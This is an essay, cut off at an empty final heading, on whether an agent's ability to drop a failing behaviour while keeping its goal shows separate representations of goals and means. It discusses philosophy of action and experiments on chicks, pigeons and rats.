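# Separate representation of goals and means, and belief-desire explanation

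## Giving up a behaviour while keeping the goal

A driver on her way to a shop finds the usual road closed, so she takes another road to the same shop. She has given up one behaviour and kept the goal it served. Philosophers and psychologists have treated this ordinary kind of flexibility as evidence about an agent's internal states. If an agent can keep pursuing a goal after giving up the behaviour that used to serve it, the agent seems to need one internal state for the goal and another for the way to reach it. How much this inference proves, and about which animals and machines, is a question for the philosophy of mind and the psychology of animal learning. It bears on the older question of when it is right to explain a creature's behaviour by its beliefs and desires.

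### Goals, means and reasons

A goal is the outcome toward which an agent directs its behaviour, such as getting food. A means is a behaviour by which the agent may reach the goal, such as pressing a lever or driving down a certain road. Psychologists also use "goal" for the inner state that guides the behaviour, and mixing the two uses causes confusion. *Understanding and sharing intentions* (Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues, 2005) reserves the word for the inner state and calls the outcome "the desired result". The outcome is the safer meaning for the argument below, because it is disputed whether an agent has a distinct inner state for the outcome.

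What counts as a goal also depends on the level one starts from. In an example from Tomasello and colleagues, someone who wants a box open goes to fetch the key, so having the key is a subgoal. But she may want the box open only because it holds a birthday present, in which case opening it is also a means. Tomasello and colleagues also give a way to find out which level matters to an agent. A child walks up to a closed box with her new scissors, and somebody else opens it before she gets there. She will be pleased if she wanted the box open, but not if she wanted to cut it open herself. The same test applies to the driver. If she had gone out to enjoy the usual road, reaching the shop by the river would not have been a success.

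A representation is an internal state that stands for something, as the belief that the river road is open stands for the road's condition. An explicit representation holds its information in an inner item that the system can read and use directly. An implicit representation has no such item, and only the system's dispositions to behave or process information in certain ways carry its information. For example, a man who always leaves for the shop at five behaves in a way that suits its closing at half past five, but he may have no inner record of the closing time. The philosopher Hurley has something like this in mind in *Making sense of animals* (in *Rational Animals?*, 2006) when she describes practical knowledge as "implicit in procedures" that belong to one context or function.

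A belief-desire explanation accounts for an action by what the agent wanted and how the agent believed the action would get it. Philosophers also call it folk-psychological explanation, because people give such explanations all the time without any training in psychology. Its traditional form is the practical syllogism, which goes back to Aristotle. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* sets it out, the major premise corresponds to the agent's goal and the minor premise to the agent's view of how to attain it. Donald Davidson, whose work from 1963 onwards gave the philosophy of action its standard theory, matched a desire to the major premise and a belief to the minor one. For the driver this gives:

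- Desire: I want to get to the shop.
- Belief: taking the river road will get me to the shop.
- Action: she takes the river road.

"Desire" is a broad term that covers any favourable attitude, from an urge to a sense of duty. Davidson called a suitable pair of attitude and belief the primary reason for an action and, as Speaks (2004) explains in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, held that primary reasons are causes. The causal claim matters because a desire and a belief can make sense of an action without being why the person did it. Our driver, for example, might want to reach the shop and believe that the river road leads there, yet take it only because a policeman waved her down it. Many philosophers now think that intentions are distinct states that can't be reduced to desires and beliefs, but the pairing of a goal with a view about how to reach it has survived.

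When the road closes, the driver's belief changes but her desire stays the same. The syllogism can easily represent this because it has a separate line for each. But it takes an argument to show that the driver herself has two states corresponding to the two parts of the explanation.

### The argument in steps

Let G be the goal, M the behaviour that the agent gives up and N the behaviour that replaces it.

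1. At first the agent does M for the sake of G.
2. When M no longer works, the agent stops doing M and tries N, also for the sake of G.
3. Something in the agent sustains the pursuit of G. It survives the change, since the pursuit goes on.
4. Something in the agent directed that pursuit into M. It does not survive the change, since the agent no longer does M.
5. No single state can both survive a change and be lost in it.
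6. The agent therefore has at least two states, one that sustains the pursuit of G and another that directed the pursuit into M.

I think most readers will accept the reasoning if they accept its premises, but the premises need more care. When a dam blocks water, the water may reach the sea by another channel without anything in the water having changed. Similarly, a driver who changes route only because she can't get past a barrier gives us no evidence yet that anything in her has changed. A driver who hears about the closure on the radio and turns off a mile early does give us that evidence. She could still drive up to the barrier but doesn't, so something in her that used to send her that way has changed.

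There is a similar doubt about what persists, since it might lie outside the agent. O'Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, imagines a bee in which registering nectar triggers flight directly, with no desire in between. As long as the bee senses nectar, it keeps flying toward it, even against a barrier it can never pass. Suppose such a bee happened to change course and fly at the nectar from another side. The scent would be enough to explain why it was still heading for nectar, so there would be no need to credit it with a lasting inner state for the goal. The driver, by contrast, can't see or smell the shop for most of the journey, so sensing the shop can't explain why the driver keeps heading for it.

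O'Brien argues that a desire-like state would free the bee, provided that information about the barrier could suppress the state's motivating force. This is a good reason to think that flexible creatures have desires separate from their information, but it supports slightly less than the numbered steps require. A bee whose desire no longer motivates it has stopped pursuing the nectar altogether. To give up a behaviour and keep the goal, the desire has to stay in force while the behaviour changes. O'Brien's example of a hungry cat stalking a pigeon comes closer to this. The cat notices a large dog, breaks off, and retreats to lie in the sun, where she watches to see whether the dog will move away.

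The most important words, however, are "for the sake of G". If a cat paws at a cupboard door, loses interest, wanders off and comes upon a dish of food, her wandering led to the food, but she may not have done it to get the food. Research on great ape gestures suggests one way to tell whether an animal is acting for the sake of a goal. In *Thirty years of great ape gestures*, Tomasello and Call (2018) looked for acts that an ape repeats toward a particular partner until the partner gives a particular response, and then stops. Young chimpanzees who want to play may try a series of different play gestures until the other begins to play, and researchers have found similar sequences in orangutans. Some apes walk round to the front of a partner who is looking away before making a gesture that the partner has to see. Tomasello and Call consider persisting toward a goal, and trying other means as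 necessary, a hallmark of intentional action.

When an animal stops gesturing matters as much as the variety of gestures it tries. An excited animal might produce one gesture after another simply because it is excited, so a series of gestures alone can't rule out excitement as the explanation. If the series ends when play begins, whichever gesture came last, then play is the best candidate for the goal of the gestures. But an animal following a rule to keep producing play gestures until play starts would behave the same way, which raises the question of whether such an animal is pursuing play or only behaving as if it were.

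### Recombining ends and means

The numbered steps show only that the state behind M can go while the state behind G remains. Two states are fully separable when either can change while the other stays the same, so full separability also requires a case in which the goal goes and the means remains. Without that requirement, the argument would also fit a creature whose way of getting food was just a form its hunger took, so that the know-how vanished with every meal and had to be learnt again. Such a creature could lose a technique and stay hungry, which satisfies every step, but its technique would not exist apart from its hunger. The driver provides the reverse case if she takes the river road again the next day to reach the library, because she still has what she learnt about the road while shopping, though she no longer wants to shop.

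In *Great Apes and Human Development*, Tomasello (2018) summarises the pattern in ape gestures as "same gesture for different ends, same end effected by different gestures". Young chimpanzees, for example, slap the ground both to start play and when asking to nurse. On Tomasello and Call's account, the slap gets the other animal to look in both cases, and the slapper's face and posture then show what it wants. So at the lowest level the slap has a single goal, which is attention, and the two uses differ only at the next level up. The example still shows one means serving several ends, but anyone who counts an animal's ends and means has to say at which level they are counting.

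Hurley builds her account of intentional agency on this pattern, drawing on an earlier book by Tomasello and Call. "Means and end can decouple", she writes. An agent can try, err and try again, and can try various means to one end. It can also use a familiar means for a new end or adopt a new means to an old one. Hurley describes the goal as an intervening variable, which stands between an agent's varied circumstances and its varied behaviour and organises how they are connected. This arrangement can need fewer connections. Suppose that an animal can find itself in four situations that call for food and has five ways of getting it. Connecting each situation directly to each behaviour takes twenty connections. If all four situations feed into one state and that state feeds into all five behaviours, nine connections are enough, and a sixth way of getting food adds one connection instead of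 four. Actual animals may not work like this, since evolution could have produced all twenty connections, but the possibility gives experimenters a reason to look for transfer, meaning that something the animal learns in one situation becomes available in the others without fresh training.

An animal may give up a losing behaviour in one setting but not in another. Hurley discusses an experiment in which the psychologist Sarah Boysen offered a chimpanzee called Sheba two dishes of sweets. The dish Sheba indicated went to another chimpanzee, and Sheba got the other dish. Sheba kept indicating the fuller dish well above chance, and so kept getting fewer sweets. When Boysen replaced the sweets with numerals, which Sheba had already learnt, Sheba immediately began choosing the smaller number. When the sweets came back, she returned to her old mistake. Hurley thinks the numerals gave Sheba access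 to a reason for acting that held only in that setting. Alternatively, Sheba may have had the reason all along but been unable to stop herself from gesturing at a heap of sweets. Hurley prefers the first interpretation but admits that the evidence allows both. On either interpretation, a single failure to give up a losing behaviour is poor evidence that an animal's goals and means are never separable.

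This is also why Hurley places intentional agency between rigid response to stimuli and full conceptual thought. A monkey might see that A outranks B and B outranks C, infer that A outranks C, and use that conclusion in pursuit of various goals, yet be unable to make the parallel inference about which of three trees has the most fruit. She could recombine ends and means within social life, but she could not apply the smaller parts of her thoughts, such as the relation of being greater than, outside it.

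### Capacity, separable states and discrete representations

The argument involves three claims of increasing strength, and it is easy to move from one to the next without noticing. The weakest is that the agent can switch to another behaviour that leads to G when M fails. An observer can establish this by watching the agent or, better, by interfering, without taking a view of what is inside it. Even this claim becomes contentious when it is described in terms of purpose. Tomasello and Call recall that in the mid-1980s they could not get their first study into an animal behaviour journal because behaviourist reviewers kept objecting to the word "intentional".

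A stronger claim is that the agent has separable states. The numbered steps establish this, given that the changes and the persistence are in the agent and that evidence of recombination supplies the missing direction. A "state" here is just a condition of the agent that can hold or fail to hold and that affects what the agent does. The claim leaves open where in the agent the condition is located, and whether it is located in any one place.

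The argument does not establish the strongest claim, that the agent has discrete representations, with one inner item for the goal and another for the belief about means, each of which can be identified and can act as a cause apart from the other. Plucking a guitar string harder changes its loudness but leaves its pitch much the same, while tightening it and plucking as before changes its pitch. Pitch and loudness are therefore separable in the sense the argument establishes, but they are not separate pieces of the string. Getting from separable states to discrete items requires a further premise, roughly that whatever can vary independently in an agent's behaviour has its own component in the machinery. Hurley, for one, rejects any general requirement that inner architecture mirror the structure of thought.

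The items must represent as well as be discrete, and the numbered steps establish neither. An animal might keep looking for food because of a drive, an internal state such as hunger whose function is to produce behaviour that gets food. A drive can produce this behaviour without representing food in the way that a desire for food is supposed to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Kim Sterelny argues that explanations in terms of drives can sometimes replace plausible explanations in terms of desires and be equally good. A drive that persists while the animal changes its behaviour satisfies the numbered steps.

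### Agency and belief-desire explanation

Steward (2022), in *Animal Agency*, separates the question of whether something is an agent from the question of whether its beliefs and desires explain what it does. The standard theory ties the two together because it treats an action as an event with the right mental causes. Steward uses an example of Harry Frankfurt's, in which a spider walks across the ground and a child then ties strings to its legs and moves them exactly as before. The spider made only the first set of movements, and we can know this without knowing whether spiders have anything worth calling a belief. People also scratch an itch or fiddle with their jewellery without intending to, and Steward counts these as actions too.

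We may also be sure of a belief-desire explanation but unsure whether the system it describes controls its own behaviour. O'Brien describes a computer whose behaviour we can explain by citing states that work like information and states that work like desires. She then asks whether the computer itself exercises control or is merely a place where causes operate.

The question of whether beliefs and desires explain a system's behaviour can be understood in two ways. On Daniel Dennett's view, a system has beliefs and desires just to the extent that it is useful to take the intentional stance toward it, which means predicting its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with those states. Correct predictions aren't enough to make the stance useful. As Steward reports, Dennett pointed out that we could credit a lectern with the belief that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and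 a desire to stay there, and so correctly predict that it will not move, but we could have predicted that anyway. Most defenders of the standard theory are instead realists, who hold that an agent has beliefs and desires only if it has the right internal states with the right contents. For a realist, giving up a behaviour while keeping the goal is direct, though incomplete, evidence of those states. On Dennett's view, the internal states matter less, and this flexibility counts because it makes the stance useful.

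Some philosophers doubt that belief and desire are the right terms. Two commentaries on Hurley's *Animal action in the space of reasons* (2003), where she first published her case, took up this issue. Sterelny, in *Charting control-space*, agreed with her that there is a wide range of cases between intentional agents and creatures of mere habit, and that it needs to be described, but doubted that folk psychology provides the right concepts for describing it. Godfrey-Smith, in *Folk Psychology Under Stress* (2003), raised the unresolved question of how far folk-psychological categories are meant to pick out the causal organisation of the mind. If they are not meant to, belief-desire explanation could succeed without separable inner states, and could add nothing even where such states exist.

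Adult humans are a poor test of these claims because the capacity, the states and the explanation all occur together in them. Cases where one of these is missing or doubtful are more useful. Experiments on birds and rats can vary what a behaviour achieves and what its outcome is worth, so they can help test for the two sensitivities that, as Hurley reports, Heyes and Dickinson require of intentional action. An imaginary animal that runs entirely on conditional rules of the form "in situation C, do B" tests what it takes to act "for the sake of G", as does a thermostat, which varies its output around a target with very little inside it. In a chess program or a neural network, discreteness is in doubt, since people may find it natural to say what such a system is trying to do or takes to be true without being able to point to a corresponding item inside it. Trained artificial agents and language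 models add to this difficulty because training determines how they store any goals and means they have.

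## Chicks and pigeons that approach food and lose it

If the driver stopped wanting to reach the shop, or stopped believing that the river road led there, her route should change. In *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990), the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson based a test for animals on this idea. They proposed that an action warrants a belief-desire explanation only if experiments show that it depends on both a desire for an outcome and an instrumental belief, which is a belief that the action brings about that outcome. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995), they write the belief as cause(R, access(O)), where R is the animal's response and O is the outcome. For a hen crossing a yard to a heap of corn, the belief would be that walking toward the corn gives her access to it.

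An experimenter can separately manipulate an animal's desire for an outcome and its belief that a response produces that outcome. To test for the desire, she makes the outcome unwanted and sees whether the animal stops working for it, as later experimenters did with rats that pressed levers for food. To test for the belief, she changes what the response achieves. The harshest test is an omission schedule, in which responding cancels a reward that would otherwise come. An animal that responds because it believes this brings food should stop responding after enough experience with the new arrangement.

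Heyes and Dickinson doubted that belief and desire explain why an animal walks up to food, although it looks like an easy case. Their doubt came partly from evidence about chicks.

### A food cup that runs away

*An approach through the looking-glass* (Hershberger, 1986) describes an experiment in which hungry chicks had to walk away from a food cup to reach it. The title refers to Lewis Carroll's Alice, who has the same problem behind the mirror. Hershberger trained 40 four-day-old cockerels to eat from the cup, then tested them one at a time in a narrow alley about two and a half metres long. Light-sensitive cells tracked each chick's shadow, and a motor moved the cup in the same direction as the chick. The cup moved twice as far as the chick for 20 of them and half as far for the other 20.

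If a chick walks a distance x toward the cup, and the cup moves k times as far in the same direction, the gap between them changes by (k − 1)x. When k is 2, each step toward the cup widens the gap by one step, and each step away narrows it by one step. When k is one half, the chick can still reach the cup by approaching it, but has to walk twice as far as it would if the cup stayed still.

For half the chicks in each group, only the cup moved. The others stood inside a long bottomless box that moved with the cup, so everything they could see moved. Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute to reach the food each time. It began 7.6 cm from the cup, and Hershberger moved its starting point back only after it succeeded four times in a row. At the end he switched the motor off and gave every chick ten trials with a stationary cup.

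| What moved | How far it moved | Successful trials | Successful trials with the motor off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup and surroundings | Twice as far as the chick | 22% | 97% |
| Cup and surroundings | Half as far | 94% | 96% |
| Cup alone | Twice as far | 35% | 100% |
| Cup alone | Half as far | 99% | 100% |

The chicks whose cup moved half as far did well, so the cup's movement alone did not cause the failures. The failing chicks found the food almost every time once the cup stood still, and some had run after the cup so fast that they slipped and fell, so they were not weak, slow or short of appetite. Five of the ten chicks in the worst group never succeeded four times in a row, even from 7.6 cm.

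The chicks did learn something. Where only the cup moved, a piece of glitter tape on the wall marked the spot at which chick and cup would meet. All but one of these chicks at some point succeeded four times in a row from the farthest starting point, 53 cm away, but then they got worse. Hershberger reports that a chick would first learn to walk to the tape, stop, turn and eat. As it became more proficient, it began to turn too early and chased the cup away. He thinks the tape had become a second thing to approach, in which case the chick could reach the food without having learnt that walking away from food brings it closer. This is plausible, but a chick that had learnt the detour and could not stick to it with food in sight would have behaved in much the same way.

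One bird in the moving box, Chick No. 3, found a way to get the food. He faced the side wall with his neck stretched and sidestepped until the tape above the cup was straight in front of him, then lowered his head and ate. He succeeded on 54 of his last 60 trials. When he lowered his head in the wrong place, he chased the cup like the others, but he soon gave up and went back to sidestepping. Hershberger compares him to a typist who types well on a mislabeled keyboard as long as she doesn't look down.

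Hershberger wanted to support William Powers's theory that animals act to make what they perceive match what they intend to perceive; he was not testing for beliefs. On this theory, the chick selects an object to bring closer, and its legs respond automatically to the difference between how the object looks and how the chick intends it to look. Reversing the effect of walking makes that difference grow, so the chick keeps running. The chick therefore has a goal of a sort, but this mechanism keeps no record of whether walking forward brings the food closer, which is what an instrumental belief would supply.

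### Why the pecking comes and goes

The pigeon experiments began with Brown and Jenkins, who lit a small disc on the wall, called a key, just before grain arrived in a feeder below. According to *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*, 68 of their 70 pigeons pecked the key within 160 trials, although the grain came whether they pecked or not. This is classical, or Pavlovian, conditioning, in which an animal comes to respond to a signal because food regularly follows it.

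In 1969 Williams and Williams added a penalty. A peck now turned off the light and cancelled the grain for that trial, so a pigeon could eat every time by leaving the key alone. Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi (2014) recount in *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* that most of the birds pecked less than before but did not stop, and they lost a good deal of food. In *The Role Of Positive Conditioned Reinforcement In The Maintenance Of Keypecking*, Schwartz left the key lit after a peck, and his pigeons still pecked on 50 to 66 per cent of trials, which suggests that they did not peck only because putting the light out was rewarding.

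The pecking often follows a cycle:

1. Food has regularly followed the lit key, so the key attracts pecks.
2. Each peck cancels the food, so the bird now sees the lit key without getting any grain.
3. The key no longer predicts food, and it gradually loses its attraction.
4. The bird stops pecking, and grain follows the light again.
5. The key regains its attraction, and the bird goes back to pecking.

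Heyes and Dickinson show the record of one pigeon that went through two full cycles in 40 trials, and add that such a cycle can often continue indefinitely.

The return of the pecking is the most informative step. Grain delivered while the pigeon is leaving the key alone sends it back to pecking. If the pigeon had a record of what its behaviour achieves, each of these deliveries would be further evidence that leaving the key alone works, and the bird should become less likely to peck. The grain instead affects the bird through the pairing of light and food, which makes the key more attractive regardless of what the bird did to get the grain. The key's attractiveness is enough to explain both the pecking and the pauses, without a separate state recording that pecking prevents the delivery of food.

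This matters for the argument that an animal represents goals and means separately if it gives up a behaviour while keeping the goal. The pigeon stays hungry and gives up a behaviour that no longer works, but it does so because the key has stopped attracting it. It would have done the same if the grain had stopped coming for a reason unrelated to pecking. So when an animal stops doing something that no longer works, we still need to know why it stopped.

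Switching to a better behaviour also doesn't necessarily show that an animal represents the behaviour as a means to a goal. In another of Williams and Williams's experiments, a second key lit up at the same time as the harmful one, and pecking it had no effect on the food. The pigeons moved most of their pecks to the harmless key, and when the experimenters swapped the two keys' roles, the birds soon switched too. Lesaint and colleagues reproduce this in a computer model where each key gains or loses attraction according to what follows when the bird turns to it. Food always follows the harmless key but follows the harmful one only when the bird holds back, so the harmless key becomes more attractive. The bird's own behaviour has some effect on these values, since only the key it turns to changes in value, but the model stores the result as a value attached to the key, not as information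 about pecking.

### Pigeons that hold back

Not every pigeon loses most of the food. One of Williams and Williams's birds collected more than 90 per cent of what was available. Sanabria, Sitomer and Killeen (2006), in *Negative Automaintenance Omission Training Is Effective*, report that an omission schedule almost eliminated pecking in 12 pigeons, reducing it to an average of 1.3 pecks a minute. Even birds that keep pecking may be affected by the penalty. Schwartz and Williams, in *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, compared trials on which pecking a red key cancelled the food with trials on which pecking a white key had no effect on it. They matched the frequency of food on the two kinds of trial, so that it could not explain a difference in pecking, and found that the pigeons were sensitive to the penalty.

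The model of Lesaint and colleagues suggests how one species could produce both results. It contains one system that learns what each action leads to and another that learns only how attractive each object is. A weight w settles how much each contributes:

tendency to peck = (1 − w) × advantage of pecking + w × attraction of the key

Pecking has a negative advantage here because it loses food. Holding back gets no attraction bonus because it involves no approach to an object. Suppose that pecking loses one unit of value and the key's attraction is half a unit. With w at 0.9, attraction contributes 0.45 against a loss of 0.1, and the simulated bird tends to peck. With w at 0.2, attraction contributes 0.1 against a loss of 0.8, and the bird tends to hold back. Lesaint and colleagues used these weights for the persistent and restrained birds, respectively. They adjusted the model by hand and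 aimed only at the general pattern, so its success is modest evidence that real pigeons work this way.

However, this exposes a gap in the argument from the pecking cycle. In the model, even the bird that keeps pecking has learnt that pecking leads to no food, but attraction outweighs what it has learnt. The cycle is therefore good evidence that a record of consequences does not control the peck, but much weaker evidence that the pigeon has no such record.

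### Allen and Bekoff's objections

The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff criticised Heyes and Dickinson's proposal in 1995. Bekoff works in cognitive ethology, which he defines as the "comparative, evolutionary, and ecological study" of animal minds. Much of the disagreement was about how far an artificial experiment can reveal what an animal thinks.

They argued that partial success might be enough to sustain a belief, since Hershberger's chicks reached the food on roughly 30 per cent of trials. Heyes and Dickinson answer that this can't explain the pigeons' pecking cycle, because the trials that restore the pecking are the ones on which the bird did not peck. Although their answer relies on pigeons, Hershberger's experiment supports the same reply for chicks. When a chick approached the food cup, the cup moved away twice as far, so approaching always widened the gap.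 Apart from an occasional beakful snatched as the cup drew away, the chicks succeeded by moving away from the food, so their successes should not have encouraged a belief in approaching it.

A better version of the objection is that chicks got all their food in the home cage by approaching it. Their belief that approaching food works might therefore survive ten days of contrary experience in the alley, particularly in birds less than two weeks old. Hershberger's results can't rule this out. The pigeons are harder to explain this way, since they do learn to hold back, and then lose the habit because holding back gets them food.

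Allen and Bekoff also objected that no single experiment can settle whether an animal has a certain belief, because one can always defend the claim that it does by changing another assumption, such as that the chick was hungry enough or noticed what was happening. Heyes and Dickinson reply that they accepted this in 1990 and claimed only that their criteria were useful in practice, not that they were logically conclusive. In their example of a misleading test, a researcher makes hungry rats thirsty, finds that they work for sugar water just as before, and concludes that no desire for sugar water is involved. That would be a mistake, because the change from hunger to thirst affects the rats' behaviour only if they have previously tasted the relevant food or drink while thirsty.

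But Heyes and Dickinson don't think that caution can last forever. People are so ready to see beliefs and desires that they are tempted to explain even a sunflower's turning toward the sun this way, and anyone who regards beliefs as real states should be able to say when such an explanation would be wrong. The demand is fair, but it doesn't show that their two criteria are the right ones. Allen (2001), in *Intentionality*, compares the problem with the early study of gold. Chemists needed rough signs such as colour and density at first, but defining gold by those signs would have decided in advance what later comparison was supposed to discover. Researchers can likewise use the two criteria to begin comparing animals, while keeping the criteria open to revision.

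Of the objections, Heyes and Dickinson resist the appeal to ecology most firmly. In nature food rarely comes nearer because an animal walks away from it, so a chick that always approaches food will usually do well. They take this as a reason to use unnatural arrangements. Evolution can give an animal a fixed response that suits its normal surroundings, and in those surroundings the response will look just like one based on a belief. An observer can tell the two apart only when the usual connection between behaviour and outcome no longer holds. Heyes and Dickinson seem right about this, but the animal's natural life is still relevant to how far we can generalise from a failure, because these experiments set learning against some of the strongest responses that young chicks and hungry pigeons have.

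Finally, Allen and Bekoff doubted that a mental state must produce behaviour by practical reasoning to count as belief-like. A predator's "search image" of its prey might affect its behaviour in some other way. Heyes and Dickinson ask how we could tell that such a state is about anything if the behaviour doesn't make sense in light of what the state is about. Allen and Bekoff need an answer, but this is a problem about evidence. A state that affects behaviour in odd ways might still represent something, even if nobody has found a way to show it.

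### What a failure proves

People fail tests of this kind too. Lesaint and colleagues mention an experiment by Guitart-Masip and colleagues in which many participants struggled to learn to earn a reward by doing nothing. Heyes and Dickinson themselves, in their 1990 paper, illustrated the cycle of approach and withdrawal with the love life of a man called Tony. Nobody would infer from it that Tony had no beliefs about what his actions achieve, and it would be just as hasty to infer this about a pigeon because it pecks at a light.

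Even "pecking" may be too broad a description of what has failed. In *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon*, Schwartz and Williams (1972) timed each peck. On omission schedules almost all the pecks were shorter than 20 milliseconds, while pecks that earned food on ordinary schedules generally lasted two to five times as long. Rewarding the birds selectively affected how often they made long pecks but not short ones. They suggest that the short pecks come from the pigeon's normal way of feeding. If so, the same bird can make two movements that look alike to a casual observer, only one of which depends on its consequences.

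Judging the whole animal requires looking at a wider range of behaviour. In *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, Starzak and Newen build on Sterelny's view that a belief is information not tied to any particular behaviour. It can combine with other information and serve various desires, as the driver's knowledge of the river road served her trips to both the shop and the library. By contrast, some ants carry a dead nestmate out of the nest whenever they detect a certain acid, whatever else they want.

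Learning alone is not enough to separate a belief from its behaviour. The piping plover, a small shorebird, pretends to have a broken wing to lead predators away from its nest. It can learn that certain people are harmless, but it has only this one response to an intruder near the nest that it has classed as a predator. Starzak and Newen use Ruth Millikan's term "pushmi-pullyu representation" for a state that both registers a fact and directs a behaviour. The state that makes a pigeon peck at a lit key seems to fit, since it registers that food is coming and sends the bird to the key. Starzak and Newen think that such states become more belief-like as their information becomes available for more kinds of behaviour.

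This standard also shows how narrow the omission test is. The kind of belief Heyes and Dickinson describe is about what the animal's own action causes. A pigeon might expect food when the light comes on, and use that expectation in several ways, without having any belief about the effect of pecking. It might also, like the chimpanzee Sheba, do in one setting what it fails to do in another. To show that pigeons have no instrumental beliefs at all, an experimenter would have to find the same failure across many responses, including some that pigeons don't naturally use to feed.

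## Rats that stop working for food they no longer want

Lever pressing is a movement that rats do not naturally use to get food, so it is a fairer test of what an animal knows about its own actions than a chick's run toward a food cup or a pigeon's peck at a lit key.

### Making the food unwanted

Psychologists call the test for desire outcome devaluation, because the experimenter makes the reward unwanted after training. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, reported what became the standard version:

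1. Hungry rats learnt to press a lever for one kind of food. They also received another kind that came whatever they did.
2. Some of the rats then ate the food they had been earning and afterwards had an injection of lithium chloride, which makes a rat ill for a while. After several such pairings they ate less of it. For the other rats, the illness went with the free food instead.
3. All the rats went back to the lever, but pressing it no longer produced anything.

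The rats that no longer wanted the earned food pressed less than the others. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone can't explain the difference; it depended on which food the illness had followed.

The argument depends on step 3, in which pressing the lever delivers no food. If the lever had still delivered food, some of the rats would have pressed and then tasted something disgusting. Their pressing would have declined as any punished response does, even if they had stored nothing about which food the lever gave. In step 3, which psychologists call an extinction test, no rat presses and then tastes the food in its unwanted state. A rat can press less because of the illness only by combining the fact that pressing gives this food with the fact, learnt on a different occasion, that this food is bad. Pressing declines in any extinction test because the reward has stopped, so the relevant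 result is that it declined further in one group.

The result counted against an older theory, dating back to the psychologist Edward Thorndike, that a reward strengthens a connection between a situation and a response. Under this theory, seeing the lever comes to trigger a press, but the connection includes no information about the reward. If the rats had only such connections, making the food unappealing after training would not reduce their pressing until they had earned some of the food and eaten it.

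Rats can also track fairly small differences between outcomes. In later experiments, thirsty rats made several responses for drinks that differed only in a minor feature of their flavour. Pairing one feature with illness made the rats less likely to choose the response that had produced it, and pairing a feature with sugar made them more likely to do so. These tests, too, took place without any drinks. A general loss of appetite or of interest in the apparatus would not produce this pattern.

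### When pressing makes no difference

In 1980 Hammond tested the belief side, with thirsty rats that pressed a lever for water. At first, water could come only in a second in which the rat had pressed. Hammond then made water equally likely in the seconds without a press, and pressing declined. What had changed was the contingency of water on pressing, which we can measure as the chance of a reward with a press minus the chance of one without. With a chance of one in twenty as an illustration, the possible arrangements are:

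| Arrangement | Chance of reward with a press | Chance without a press | Contingency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 5% | 0% | +5% |
| Reward comes just as often without pressing | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| Omission schedule | 0% | 5% | −5% |

In the middle row, a reward follows a press exactly as often as during training, so a mechanism that strengthened pressing whenever a reward came after it would keep the rat pressing. The rat stops, which suggests it has registered that pressing no longer earns it any extra reward.

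Free rewards might reduce pressing simply because they fill the rat up or give it something else to do, such as waiting at the dispenser. To test the second explanation, experimenters have trained rats on two actions that earn different foods, then given them one of the foods for free. Waiting at the dispenser should interfere with both actions equally, but the rats cut back mainly on the action that earned the food they were now getting for free.

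Dickinson and colleagues tried the omission schedule in 1998 on rats that had already learnt to press for food. The rats learnt to hold back, but much less readily if they had been trained extensively. But Hurley reports, from the work of Heyes and Dickinson, that rats keep approaching the place where food arrives even when approaching it stops the food from coming. An animal can therefore be sensitive to the consequences of one behaviour but not another.

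A rat that passes both kinds of test meets Heyes and Dickinson's two criteria for a belief-desire explanation. It also comes close to showing that its goals and means are fully separable. In Hammond's experiment, the rats' information about the lever changed, but they still wanted water. In the devaluation experiment, the food lost its value, but the rats must have kept the information about which food the lever gave, because they used it to decide how much to press.

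### Tasting the food again

In many experiments, a rat that has been ill after eating a food doesn't immediately stop working for it. The introduction to *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes how Balleine and Dickinson compared two explanations of how illness devalues a food in the early 1990s. In the first, sugar water becomes a signal that illness is coming, so a rat that has been ill once after drinking it should press a lever for it less from then on. In the second, the illness leaves a hidden link between the sugar water and feeling sick, and the sugar water loses its value only when the rat next drinks it and finds it disgusting.

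Thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar water in a single session and then received the injection. Some of them drank sugar water again before the test, and only these rats pressed less. Balleine and Dickinson attributed the difference to incentive learning, which means learning how good or bad an outcome is by consuming it.

People may know something like this from experience. Suppose the driver on her way to the shop is going there for a pie, and that she had a stomach bug the night after she last ate one. She sets off as usual, but the first bite turns her stomach. The following week she stays at home. Her plan for the trip was sensible given the value she placed on a pie, but that value was out of date.

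After sugar has been followed by illness, rats visit the place where it arrives less often, even before they taste it again, but they press the lever as often as before. Hurley concludes that the two behaviours may draw on different stores of knowledge, and says that rats "have to be reminded" that they no longer like the sugar. "Reminded" doesn't quite fit the two-step explanation, in which the rat has not yet found out that sugar tastes bad. But she is right that something in the rat has already registered the illness, because otherwise the visits would not have declined.

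In 1992 and 1994, however, the psychologist Robert Rescorla found that rats pressed less after a single pairing of food with illness, even though they had not tasted the food again. Balleine and colleagues noticed that their own rats had needed to push open a panel to reach the food after pressing the lever, so the lever press was the first of two responses. Rescorla's apparatus had let rats go straight from the lever to the food.

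To see whether this mattered, they trained 16 thirsty rats to press a lever and pull a chain in a fixed order, with half pressing first and half pulling first. After long training with water as the reward, every rat had one session in which the sequence earned sugar water. Eight rats were injected immediately afterwards and the other eight six hours later, too late to put them off what they drank. During the sugar session, both groups had performed each action at similar rates, between 5.5 and 6.9 responses a minute. In a half-hour test without sugar the next day, the groups did not differ on the first action, but the rats injected immediately performed the second significantly less often. In another experiment, all the rats were injected immediately and half then drank sugar water again. The extra drink reduced the first action but had no effect on the second.

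The lever and chain were swapped between rats, so the kind of movement can't explain the difference. An action that comes just before food seems to be influenced in the same way as approach, and its rate changes as soon as the food is linked to illness. An action earlier in the sequence depends on the value the rat has learnt by tasting the food. This makes it harder to use devaluation as a test for desire. An experimenter who left out the second taste could wrongly conclude that a rat's pressing did not depend on wanting the sugar. An experimenter who measured only the last action before the food could find a decline and attribute it to a change of desire, when it was caused by the same kind of conditioning that draws a pigeon to a lit key.

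### Where the value of the food is stored

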